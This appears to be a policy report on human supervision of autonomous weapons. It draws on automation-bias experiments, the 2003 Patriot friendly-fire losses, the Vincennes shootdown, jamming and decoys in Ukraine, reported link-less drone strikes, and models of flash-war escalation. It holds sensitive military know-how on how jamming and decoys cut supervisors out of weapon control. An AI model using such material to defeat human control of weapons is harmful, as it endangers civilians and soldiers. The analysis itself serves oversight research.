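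*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile.

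When a robot disagreed with their first judgement of "enemy" or "civilian", people reversed it in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, and in 67.3% of cases in an online experiment with 423. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Participants had been told beforehand that the robot could make mistakes. The robot's appearance made little difference. A plain machine that answered through a text box changed people's minds in 65.1% of cases, and a talking humanoid did so in 67.9%. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to abandon a first judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests that they took the task seriously.

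It is debatable whether this was overtrust. On average, participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. They could not see the marked image again and never learned which answers had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was random. In that position, it may be sensible to defer to an adviser one assumes is competent. Holbrook and colleagues counter that participants might reasonably have disregarded a robot that said it was fallible and then contradicted them half the time.

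Whichever reading is right, a weapon supervisor may be in much the same position, with a brief look at the target, no second source and no quick way to learn whether the last decision was correct. The lower rates in the aircraft experiment are not strictly comparable, partly because they include cases where the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. But the aircraft pictures were easier, so people could check the advice against them, and that probably explains a good part of the difference.

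### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot, which can shoot down both aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator vetoes. Hawley traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army then came to rely on it.

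In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. On a Patriot battery's display it appeared as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew queried its transponder, received no reply and fired in self-defence. The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, named eight contributory factors. Several of them had been in place before the crew saw anything:

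- **Classification rules.** The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
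- **Missing links.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training.** The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or false alarms.

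If the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing course would probably have led the software to reclassify it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The two findings are compatible, but the British one is more useful because a crew that followed the rules still killed two people on their own side, so the rules needed changing as well as the transponder.

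A day or so later, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery and hit its radar, but nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. According to Fox News, the Patriot had first mistakenly tracked the F-16. The pilot, much like the crew that shot down the Tornado, misjudged a threat from incomplete information while apparently under threat.

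After the loss of the Tornado, commanders let batteries stay in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley describes how this failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's seeker to find, and it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. UPI (2003) reported that White, in a last e-mail home, had described avoiding American Patriots as a top concern.

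The official account differs from Hawley's in one important respect. According to Central Command's summary, as quoted in a news story that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the operators were convinced they were tracking a real missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Hawley's version is a bigger problem for supporters of human approval because, if he is right, a person gave what amounted to permission to fire without knowing it.

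The Defense Science Board nonetheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. The Board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on poor identification equipment, whose faults were already known from exercises, and on weak links between air-defence systems. In its words, "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

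The Board's figures show why trusting the system seemed reasonable but was dangerous. Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. But a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how likely it is that a declared threat is real. Nine of the eleven engagements (82%) were against real missiles, so nearly one in five was a mistake, not counting false alarms on which crews held their fire. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 1,000 and crews had fired every time, only 9 of 50 engagements would have been against real missiles. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, alarms from even a very accurate classifier deserve suspicion.

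Better training would have helped, but crews had been losing the necessary skills for years. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had declined. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. He argues that the Army then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official policy on human control.

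### What the crew of the Vincennes got wrong

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was in a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, and the airliner had just taken off from an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Some of the ship's crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing.

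Accounts differ on how much the ship's Aegis system helped. Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. SIPRI's more cautious account is that Aegis did not identify the aircraft but displayed information from which a calmer crew could have done so. The crew's main failure was in understanding the information they had.

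Researchers later found similar problems when they tested experienced naval teams on demanding air-defence scenarios. Teams periodically lost track of the situation. Time pressure and ambiguous information made them more likely to look for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Operators who relied on memory mixed up the numbers that identify radar tracks.

No general instruction to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would have prevented both losses, because more trust in the machine would probably have saved the airliner, while less trust might have saved the Tornado.

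### Whether human judgement is idealised

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes a broader argument of this kind in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who is rational, compassionate and in control. Real soldiers are often frightened, angry or exhausted, and they have the same cognitive biases as everyone else. If the aim is to protect civilians, a weapon only has to do better than they do. The *Vincennes* is good evidence for this view. The drone experiments also support it to some extent, since people in them were wrong about a third of the time before the robot had offered any advice.

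Some simple arithmetic helps to show when adding a person reduces mistakes. Suppose that a machine's recommendation is wrong with probability *e*. A reviewer catches a wrong recommendation with probability *c*, but overturns a correct one with probability *a*. The review reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *a*

If 2% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, the review prevents one mistake in every 100 recommendations. But if the reviewer also overturns 3% of the correct ones, the review adds almost three mistakes. In the 2003 Patriot record, about 18% of engagements were mistaken. At that higher rate, a reviewer who caught half the errors would reduce the total as long as they overturned fewer than 11% of the correct decisions. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which no commander would do. Letting a missile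 through to a crowded base may be far worse than firing at empty air, and shooting down an airliner may be worse still.

Heller is right that autonomous weapons should be compared with real people, but it doesn't follow that removing people would make things better. A reviewer is most useful when their errors are independent of the machine's, which requires a separate source of information. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information beyond the display that had misled them. The British inquiry thought a crew with better communications would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

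One serious objection to Heller is that a software fault can recur in every unit that runs the same program, whereas one crew's bad decision affects only what is within range of its weapon. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the field in 2003, and any of them using the same broad criteria might have misclassified an aircraft on the same path with the same dead transponder. But human errors can also spread. The Army taught its crews the same trust in the system, so their mistakes were hardly independent either.

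Another argument for human supervision is that a person has to be responsible for a killing, since nobody can put a program on trial. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) treats accountability as something that designers of military decision aids have to consider from the start. The Patriot cases suggest that having a person at the console does not settle who is responsible. Investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case. After the loss of the F/A-18, according to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had not stopped the engagement, but Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody. Hawley thought a reprimand unwarranted, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. If so, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who wrote the rules, set the criteria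 and cut the training, and keeping an operator in the loop may draw attention away from them.

### How well the remedies work

Training is the most popular remedy, and the West Point results offer some support for it. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. But switching peaked among people with moderate knowledge, which is a reason for caution about short introductory courses.

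The content of training matters at least as much as its length, as the experience of Patriot crews taught to trust the system showed. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to the course and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley still found in 2017 that the training was too short and that operators moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

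Another approach is to change what the operator sees. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from the next Tomahawk prototype. The software would still do the tedious work of finding every missile that could reach the new target, but the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. They cite a 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which accurate advice improved decisions but wrong advice made them worse than no advice. Sarter and Schroeder, who ran that study, recommended using displays to present information rather than recommend actions, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. This is sensible for a controller with minutes to spare, but harder to apply to a ship's crew with 13 seconds, who may need the recommendation because they have no time to work through the data.

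Good displays also have limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus's and Boeing's design philosophies and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It finds no single approach that avoids the problem.

Designers could also show how uncertain the machine is, though the evidence for this is mixed. The cadets considered whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested, while the comparable civilians ignored it. Most of Holbrook's participants still deferred to the robot after its general warning that it could be wrong. Neither experiment gave people a separate confidence level for each target. That would be more useful in principle, but only if the levels were reliable, and the software that misclassified interference as a ballistic missile might have assigned that classification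 a high confidence.

Forced checks require the operator to do something before accepting the output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs actively prompt users to think critically and verify the output independently. Simplified or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A common proposal is for operators to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The drone and aircraft experiments both did this, but in the drone experiments most people still abandoned their recorded judgement when the robot disagreed, so recording a judgement apparently offers little protection when the operator has no evidence to support it.

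A check also has to do what the operator thinks it does. The standby rule for Patriot launchers was a forced check, and it failed because in automatic mode the order to get ready was also the order to fire. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That probably protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to obtain such approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

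## Jamming, deception and lost communication links

Even an alert, well-trained and unhurried supervisor needs to receive information about the target and send commands to the weapon. On a ship, these signals can run through cables inside the hull. Signals to and from a drone ten kilometres away usually travel by radio, and an enemy can interfere with them without going near the supervisor.

### How an enemy cuts the supervisor out

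Jamming, the simplest method, floods the frequencies that a drone and its operator use, so that neither can pick out the other's signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable target out to about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. The small jammers matter a great deal for supervision because they can cut the link in the last seconds of an attack. For example, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. If it loses its link at that distance, the operator can't call off the attack when a child walks out of a doorway during those 11 seconds.

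A drone can lose its communication link because of enemy jamming, jamming by its own side, or hills and buildings that block radio signals. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces complained that Ukrainian jamming frequently disrupted Ukrainian drones. A drone often cannot distinguish these causes, so a rule written for enemy jamming will also apply when a hill blocks the signal.

Interference too weak to break a link can still slow it. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds for some drone pilots. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is responding to a position the vehicle has already left.

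Satellite navigation signals are faint when they reach the ground, so an enemy can drown them out or imitate them. If a drone accepts a false signal, it calculates the wrong position and the supervisor's map shows the same error. The error also shifts any geographic limits on the mission, so a false signal can defeat both the restrictions set before launch and the supervision afterwards. Some drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images, but this works less well in fog, at night or over featureless land.

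Decoys deceive the sensors but leave the communication link intact. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys. A good decoy fools both the operator and the software because they rely on the same camera, so an operator can follow every procedure correctly and still approve an attack on a decoy. CSIS writes in one place that AI software counters decoys that deceive the human eye, and in another that decoys confound both algorithms and operators. Both statements can be true at different times, because each side keeps changing its decoys and its software. Checking with a different kind of sensor helps more than looking at the same image again. For example, a thermal camera can show whether a vehicle's engine has been running.

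### How jamming pushed Ukraine and Russia towards autonomy

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, pilots flew most small attack drones by radio, using video from the drone's camera. This method quickly proved vulnerable to jamming. The American company Skydio had built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when US enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan did little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and in Ukraine it suffered communication failures and lost range. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap attack drones had success rates of only 10 to 15%, and that even highly skilled pilots typically achieved 30 to 50%.

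The main response to jamming was autonomous final guidance, in which software completes the attack on a target the pilot has picked. In combat the software locked on at about one kilometre on average, well outside the range of a small jammer, so cutting the link near the target no longer protected it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, reports that Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition gained machine vision in mid to late 2023. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with similar abilities in March 2024. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of another such drone, the Tyuvik.

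According to CSIS, whose figures date from about 2024 to early 2025, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. That would reduce the average number of drones needed for each success from between five and ten to fewer than two, which agrees with CSIS's separate estimate that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine. But both estimates come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and a strike could count as accurate if it landed within a "reasonable radius". The improvement is probably real and large, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

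Use of AI-enhanced drones has grown from a small base. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, which describes trials in 2026, reports that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry gives no starting figure and no number of failed attempts, so the increase shows wider use but not necessarily better drones. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones.

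The ministry says a human still decides to carry out each strike. That is accurate for final guidance, but the decision now comes earlier. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour locks on one kilometre from the target and loses its link at 300 metres, the operator has about 25 seconds to change their mind. If it locks on at 500 metres, the operator has about seven seconds.

The same technology raises fewer difficulties when the target is uncrewed. Chomsky, in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*, describes an interceptor that automates 95% of the work of bringing down a long-range attack drone. The operator selects the target and gives the command, and the interceptor then steers itself. Because nobody is on board the target, the operator seldom needs to call off the attack after that, although debris can still hurt people below.

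Jamming is a strong reason for autonomy, but it does not make autonomy unavoidable. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed and control of the drone within the cable's length. Better radios also help. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that fly in groups without satellite navigation, over secure, jam-resistant links, until an operator takes manual control for the final minutes. Software does the routine flying and a person handles the end, the reverse of a drone with final guidance.

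Other pressures besides jamming also favor autonomy. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot puts fewer people at risk. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, expects electronic warfare eventually to make satellite navigation impossible across all of Russia, which would force Ukraine to find another way to guide its long-range drones. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report from November, describes autonomous weapons as not yet widely used, though analysts have noted Russian deployments in Ukraine and American ones in Iran.

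### The ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said the company put its drones into a "Terminator Mode" and sent them to the front with no video feed or any other connection. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told New Scientist. He also said his company had not repeated the test.

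Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the test involved ten drones, which cut their own communications link, and took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports that at least two soldiers were killed.

If Kokhanovskyy is right, people chose the area, launched the drones and switched on the mode, and were then out of the loop. Disconnecting the drones was part of the test, not the result of enemy jamming.

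The test is plausible but unproven. The only evidence is the word of one manufacturer with a commercial interest in the technology, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. If a drone sends back no video, any count of the dead has to come from some other observation. CSIS concluded from its interviews that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, which is compatible with a single unpublicised trial but hardly supports it.

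Ukraine's defence ministry openly tests and buys AI for the final stage of an interception, so Small Wars Journal's claim that Ukraine prohibits AI in that stage can't be right as stated. The restriction the ministry describes concerns who decides to strike.

### The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the attack for the *New York Times* in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told him that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

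Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news outlet, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects it had been trained to attack.

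Sources outside the Ukrainian government support some of this. *Times* journalists photographed the computers in two drones that failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza points out that the *Times* article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. So the claim that this drone worked the same way depends on Ukrainian investigators, whose country is a party to the war. The case is still considerably stronger than the one near Bakhmut, because the investigators examined the physical remains and their findings are consistent with one another.

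Russian operators chose to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, and the drone crashed before it reached any target. The software therefore decided less than the headlines suggest, and it did not pick out three people and attack them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a new treaty, writes that the operators selected a target category and not a victim. On Kramer's account they had also selected a place, and much of the responsibility follows from that choice. A pilot with a live picture might have avoided the wall or turned away on seeing people run, but might also have hit the tanks and killed more people. It is reasonably well established that nobody was in a position to call the attack off.

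Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or attacked, and that only the instructions given before launch remain relevant to assigning blame. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage is a partial exception because it preserved the terrain images and target types, but these were readable only because they were not encrypted. CSIS recommends encryption to stop an enemy from copying the software, but encryption would also keep investigators from reading it.

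### What a weapon can do when the link fails

The Molniya had no communication link. For weapons that have one, someone must decide before launch which of five basic responses to use when the link fails.

| Response | Who decided | What the enemy gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort: land, crash or self-destruct | The designer or commander who set the rule | Stops every attack it can jam, and may capture the drone | The drone comes down on people, or troops lose support they were relying on |
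| Wait: circle until the link returns | The commander, who leaves the attack itself to the operator | Time to move the target or shoot the drone down | The battery runs out, or the link never returns |
| Return to a set point | The commander who chose the point | Stops the attack, though the drone survives | False position data sends the drone elsewhere, or the enemy follows it to its crew |
| Continue against an approved target | The operator, from what they last saw | Little from jamming alone | Civilians arrive, the target surrenders, or the software switches to a similar object |
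| Choose new targets | The commander who set the area and target types, while software picks each target | Nothing from jamming, but decoys can draw attacks | The weapon attacks something that no person has examined |

Engineers can combine these responses, for example by having a drone circle for 30 seconds and then return. The right response depends largely on how quickly the target area changes. The last view of a parked rocket launcher in an empty field may stay accurate for minutes, but a view of a street market is out of date almost at once.

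Final guidance relies on the weapon continuing against an approved target after the link is lost, which preserves a real human decision about a particular object. But if the software loses its lock on a vehicle behind a tree and finds a similar one on the other side, it can end up choosing a new target that the operator has never seen. A strict design would abandon the attack after losing the lock for more than a moment, which would also prevent some successful strikes.

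An enemy who learns how a drone responds to losing its link can trigger that response, such as returning home, by switching on a jammer. A drone that responds by looking for new targets is more dangerous, because the enemy can choose where human supervision ends, perhaps over a village.

### Authority that lasts and authority that lapses

The five responses reflect a choice about whether a weapon may attack when it receives no signal from its supervisor. Under revocable authority, it may attack until someone withdraws permission, while under renewable authority, permission expires unless someone extends it. The two work almost identically when the link is good, since the supervisor can stop an attack either way.

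If a weapon has revocable authority, jamming can block the order to stop, and the attack goes ahead even if the supervisor saw the mistake in time. If the authority must be renewed, jamming disarms the weapon by blocking the extension. The veto and approval defaults fail in much the same two ways.

The size of the trade-off is easy to estimate. Let *q* be the share of attacks that a supervisor would want to stop after launch, and *L* the chance that the link is down when it matters:

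- Revocable authority: *q* × *L* of all attacks go ahead although the supervisor would have stopped them.
- Renewable authority: (1 − *q*) × *L* of all attacks fail although the supervisor would have allowed them.

If a supervisor would want to stop 2% of attacks and the link fails half the time, then in 100 attacks revocable authority lets one bad attack through, while renewable authority loses 49 good ones. An army under pressure will be tempted to accept the one bad attack, especially if the 49 would have protected its own soldiers. If the supervisor would want to stop 20% of attacks, as might happen in a town, revocable authority lets 10 bad attacks through and renewable authority loses 40 good ones. Renewable authority is the better choice for anyone who considers a wrongful attack more than four times as bad as a lost one, as most people would if the attack might kill a family.

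In this calculation, heavier jamming makes both kinds of failure more common but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. This is a reason not to relax the rule merely because the enemy jams more. But the calculation assumes that links fail equally often in good and bad attacks, and an enemy can make that assumption false by jamming most heavily around its decoys.

Renewable authority also needs a time limit, and no limit suits every case. With a five-second limit, a small jammer around the target is enough to disarm the drone from the example, which needs 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. With a 15-second limit, the drone can reach the target, but it may also fly more than 400 metres after the supervisor has lost all influence over it. Wide-area jamming that lasts for minutes would disarm the drone under either limit.

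Renewing permissions also adds work. A supervisor with ten drones and 15-second permissions would have to renew one every 1.5 seconds, far too often to think about any of them. Software could send the renewals automatically, but then their arrival would show only that the radio was working, not that a person was still watching. Renewals and stop orders also need protection against forgery, because a false command could prolong an attack or end it.

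A practical compromise is to give a weapon that loses its link just enough time to finish attacking a target that a person has already approved, but to bar it from looking for others. The enemy can then prevent new attacks by jamming but cannot easily save an approved target. This still allows the occasional wrongful attack in the final seconds, and it does not help an army whose drones lose their links before finding a target. That army has to accept fewer attacks, control its drones by cable, or let the software choose targets.

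### Why good test results may not last

Seven companies took part in the 2026 Ukrainian trials of final guidance. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in up to three attempts.

So few attempts are weak evidence of a drone's reliability. A drone with a true hit rate of 70% would pass such a test 78% of the time, and one with a hit rate of 50% would pass half the time. The ministry's description also mentions no jamming or decoys, and the target did not try to fool the software. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes a harder trial, in which eight manufacturers' drones flew missions of up to 25 kilometres under several kinds of electronic warfare.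 Only "certain solutions" completed the full cycle. The drones and tasks were different, so the two results are not directly comparable.

CSIS reports a similar gap between optimal conditions and combat for target recognition. Drones could recognise targets from up to two kilometres away in optimal conditions, but from about one kilometre on average in combat. The shorter range halves the time an operator has to reconsider after the software locks on.

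More trials on the same range would not show how a weapon will perform against an enemy who watches which attacks succeed and adapts. A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every other drone with the same software until the developers retrain it. A model that was right nine times out of ten in testing may then be wrong nearly every time about one kind of object, and the operator could not tell this from the average test result.

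In Zaporizhzhia, the cycle of adaptation took weeks. Ukraine says that Russia began testing autonomous drones there in May 2026. Jamming the link between pilot and drone had been one of Ukraine's main defences, but it did not work on these drones because they had no such link. By 9 July, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed interception of the new Molniya, which defenders had shot down with gunfire.

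A more informative trial would let an opposing team change its jamming and decoys between attempts and repeat the exercise after each software update. It would also test the operators by giving them a frozen or false picture and recording how often they refuse to approve the strike.

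## How opposing autonomous systems could escalate a conflict

A flash war is a hypothetical rapid escalation in which opposing automated systems react to each other. A team playing the enemy on a test range can copy the enemy's jamming and decoys but cannot run its software. So if two armies deploy autonomous weapons that return fire, nobody learns how the two systems behave together until they meet. The reasoning behind the idea of a flash war is sound within limits, but there is little evidence for it, and most of that comes from games.

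### How a flash war might start

A physicist and a political scientist, Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe political crisis in which two rivals have placed drone swarms close to each other. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each side programs its swarm to evade or counter-attack at the first sign of an attack, because a swarm that waits may lose its drones before it can use them.
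2. Each side tests its own swarm. Neither can test it against the other's.
3. One swarm's software misreads something harmless. Sunlight glints off metal and looks like a rocket flame, or a faulty drone swerves.
4. That swarm counter-attacks within a split second.
5. The other swarm's software detects an attack, this time a real one, and returns fire.
6. The first swarm's software detects the return fire, which seems to confirm its original mistake. When the commanders look at their screens, both have good evidence that the other side is attacking.

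Only the third step involves an error. After that, both swarms do what their programmers intended, so better software would make the error rarer but would not stop the escalation that follows it.

Altmann and Sauer argue that interactions between civilian programs already get out of control in this way. They cite the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market and a 2011 case in which two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The price took weeks to rise that high, so a runaway exchange can be slow if nobody is watching. One of the sellers eventually intervened, before anyone had bought the book.

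### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose one side takes an action of size *x*, such as sending one drone to attack, and each side then responds to the other's latest action with one *k* times as large. After *n* responses, the latest action has size *k*ⁿ*x*.

| Size of each answer | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the last action | 0.33*x* | 0.11*x* | 0.01*x* |
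| Equal to the last action | *x* | *x* | *x* |
| 1.2 times the last action | 2.5*x* | 6.2*x* | 38*x* |

When *k* is below 1, each response is smaller than the last and the exchange dies out. At 0.8, both sides' actions add up to 5*x*, which might still be a serious skirmish. When *k* is above 1, each response is bigger than the last until someone stops it or the weapons run out.

When two sides respond to each other's attacks, their response factors multiply. If one army responds to each attack with 0.8 times the force it received and the enemy responds with 1.4 times, the force grows by 12% with every pair of responses (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12), even though the first army programmed its system for restraint.

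Two armies can escalate a conflict even if each intends to respond with less force than it received. Suppose each responds with 0.9 times the attack it thinks it has suffered, but overestimates enemy fire by 30%. Each response is then 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 times the actual attack, so the exchange grows. Each army's own exercises would not reveal this, because the organisers know exactly what the opposing team fired, and the factor would be 0.9.

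An exchange between opposing autonomous systems grows if each response is larger than the one before it by a factor *k* greater than 1, and how fast they respond determines whether anyone can intervene. If *k* is 1.2 and there is one response a second, the action is about 38 times its original size after 20 seconds. A supervisor who takes ten seconds to review the first shot finishes when the exchange is about six times as large. At one response an hour, the same growth takes 20 hours, which leaves time for a telephone call.

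Delaying a response helps limit escalation, but delayed information makes escalation worse. Suppose each side responds once a second with 0.6 times the attack it detects. If both sides have current information, the exchange fades quickly. If each attack continues to appear in the data for two seconds, the software responds to it twice, with a total of 1.2 times its size, and the exchange grows rapidly. Jamming can cause this kind of lag.

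*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides similar evidence from a non-military simulation of 240 agents on a network in which bad behaviour was punished. When agents simply reacted to their situation, every run was stable if punishment was immediate, but 96% of runs ended in runaway behaviour if it came eight or more steps late. Agents with fixed behaviour never showed runaway behaviour, however long the delay. Likewise, a weapon that attacks only a preset list of targets, whatever the enemy does, cannot take part in a feedback loop, though it can start one.

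### Why each side might remove its own checks

An army might let its software return fire without human approval even though it doesn't have to. We can model the reason as a game between two sides, each of which either keeps or removes its human checks. The scores are illustrative, and our side's score comes first.

| | They keep their checks | They remove their checks |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep ours** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
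| **We remove ours** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a side that keeps its human checks while its enemy removes them to act faster gets the worst result. Each side's choice therefore depends on how far it trusts the other. Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 4, removing its checks alone at 3, mutual removal at 2, and keeping its checks alone at 0. If *p* is the probability that the enemy keeps its checks, then keeping one's own is worth 4*p* on average, and removing them is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds.

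In his account of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, developed for the nuclear rivalry of the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling described how such trust can break down. Each side may attack simply because it fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Suppose we are 80% sure that our rival has no wish to remove its checks, but there is a 20% chance that even a rival with no such wish would remove them out of fear of us. Our confidence that it will keep them falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which is just below the threshold. We then remove our own checks, even though neither side wanted this outcome.

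Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. But he conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

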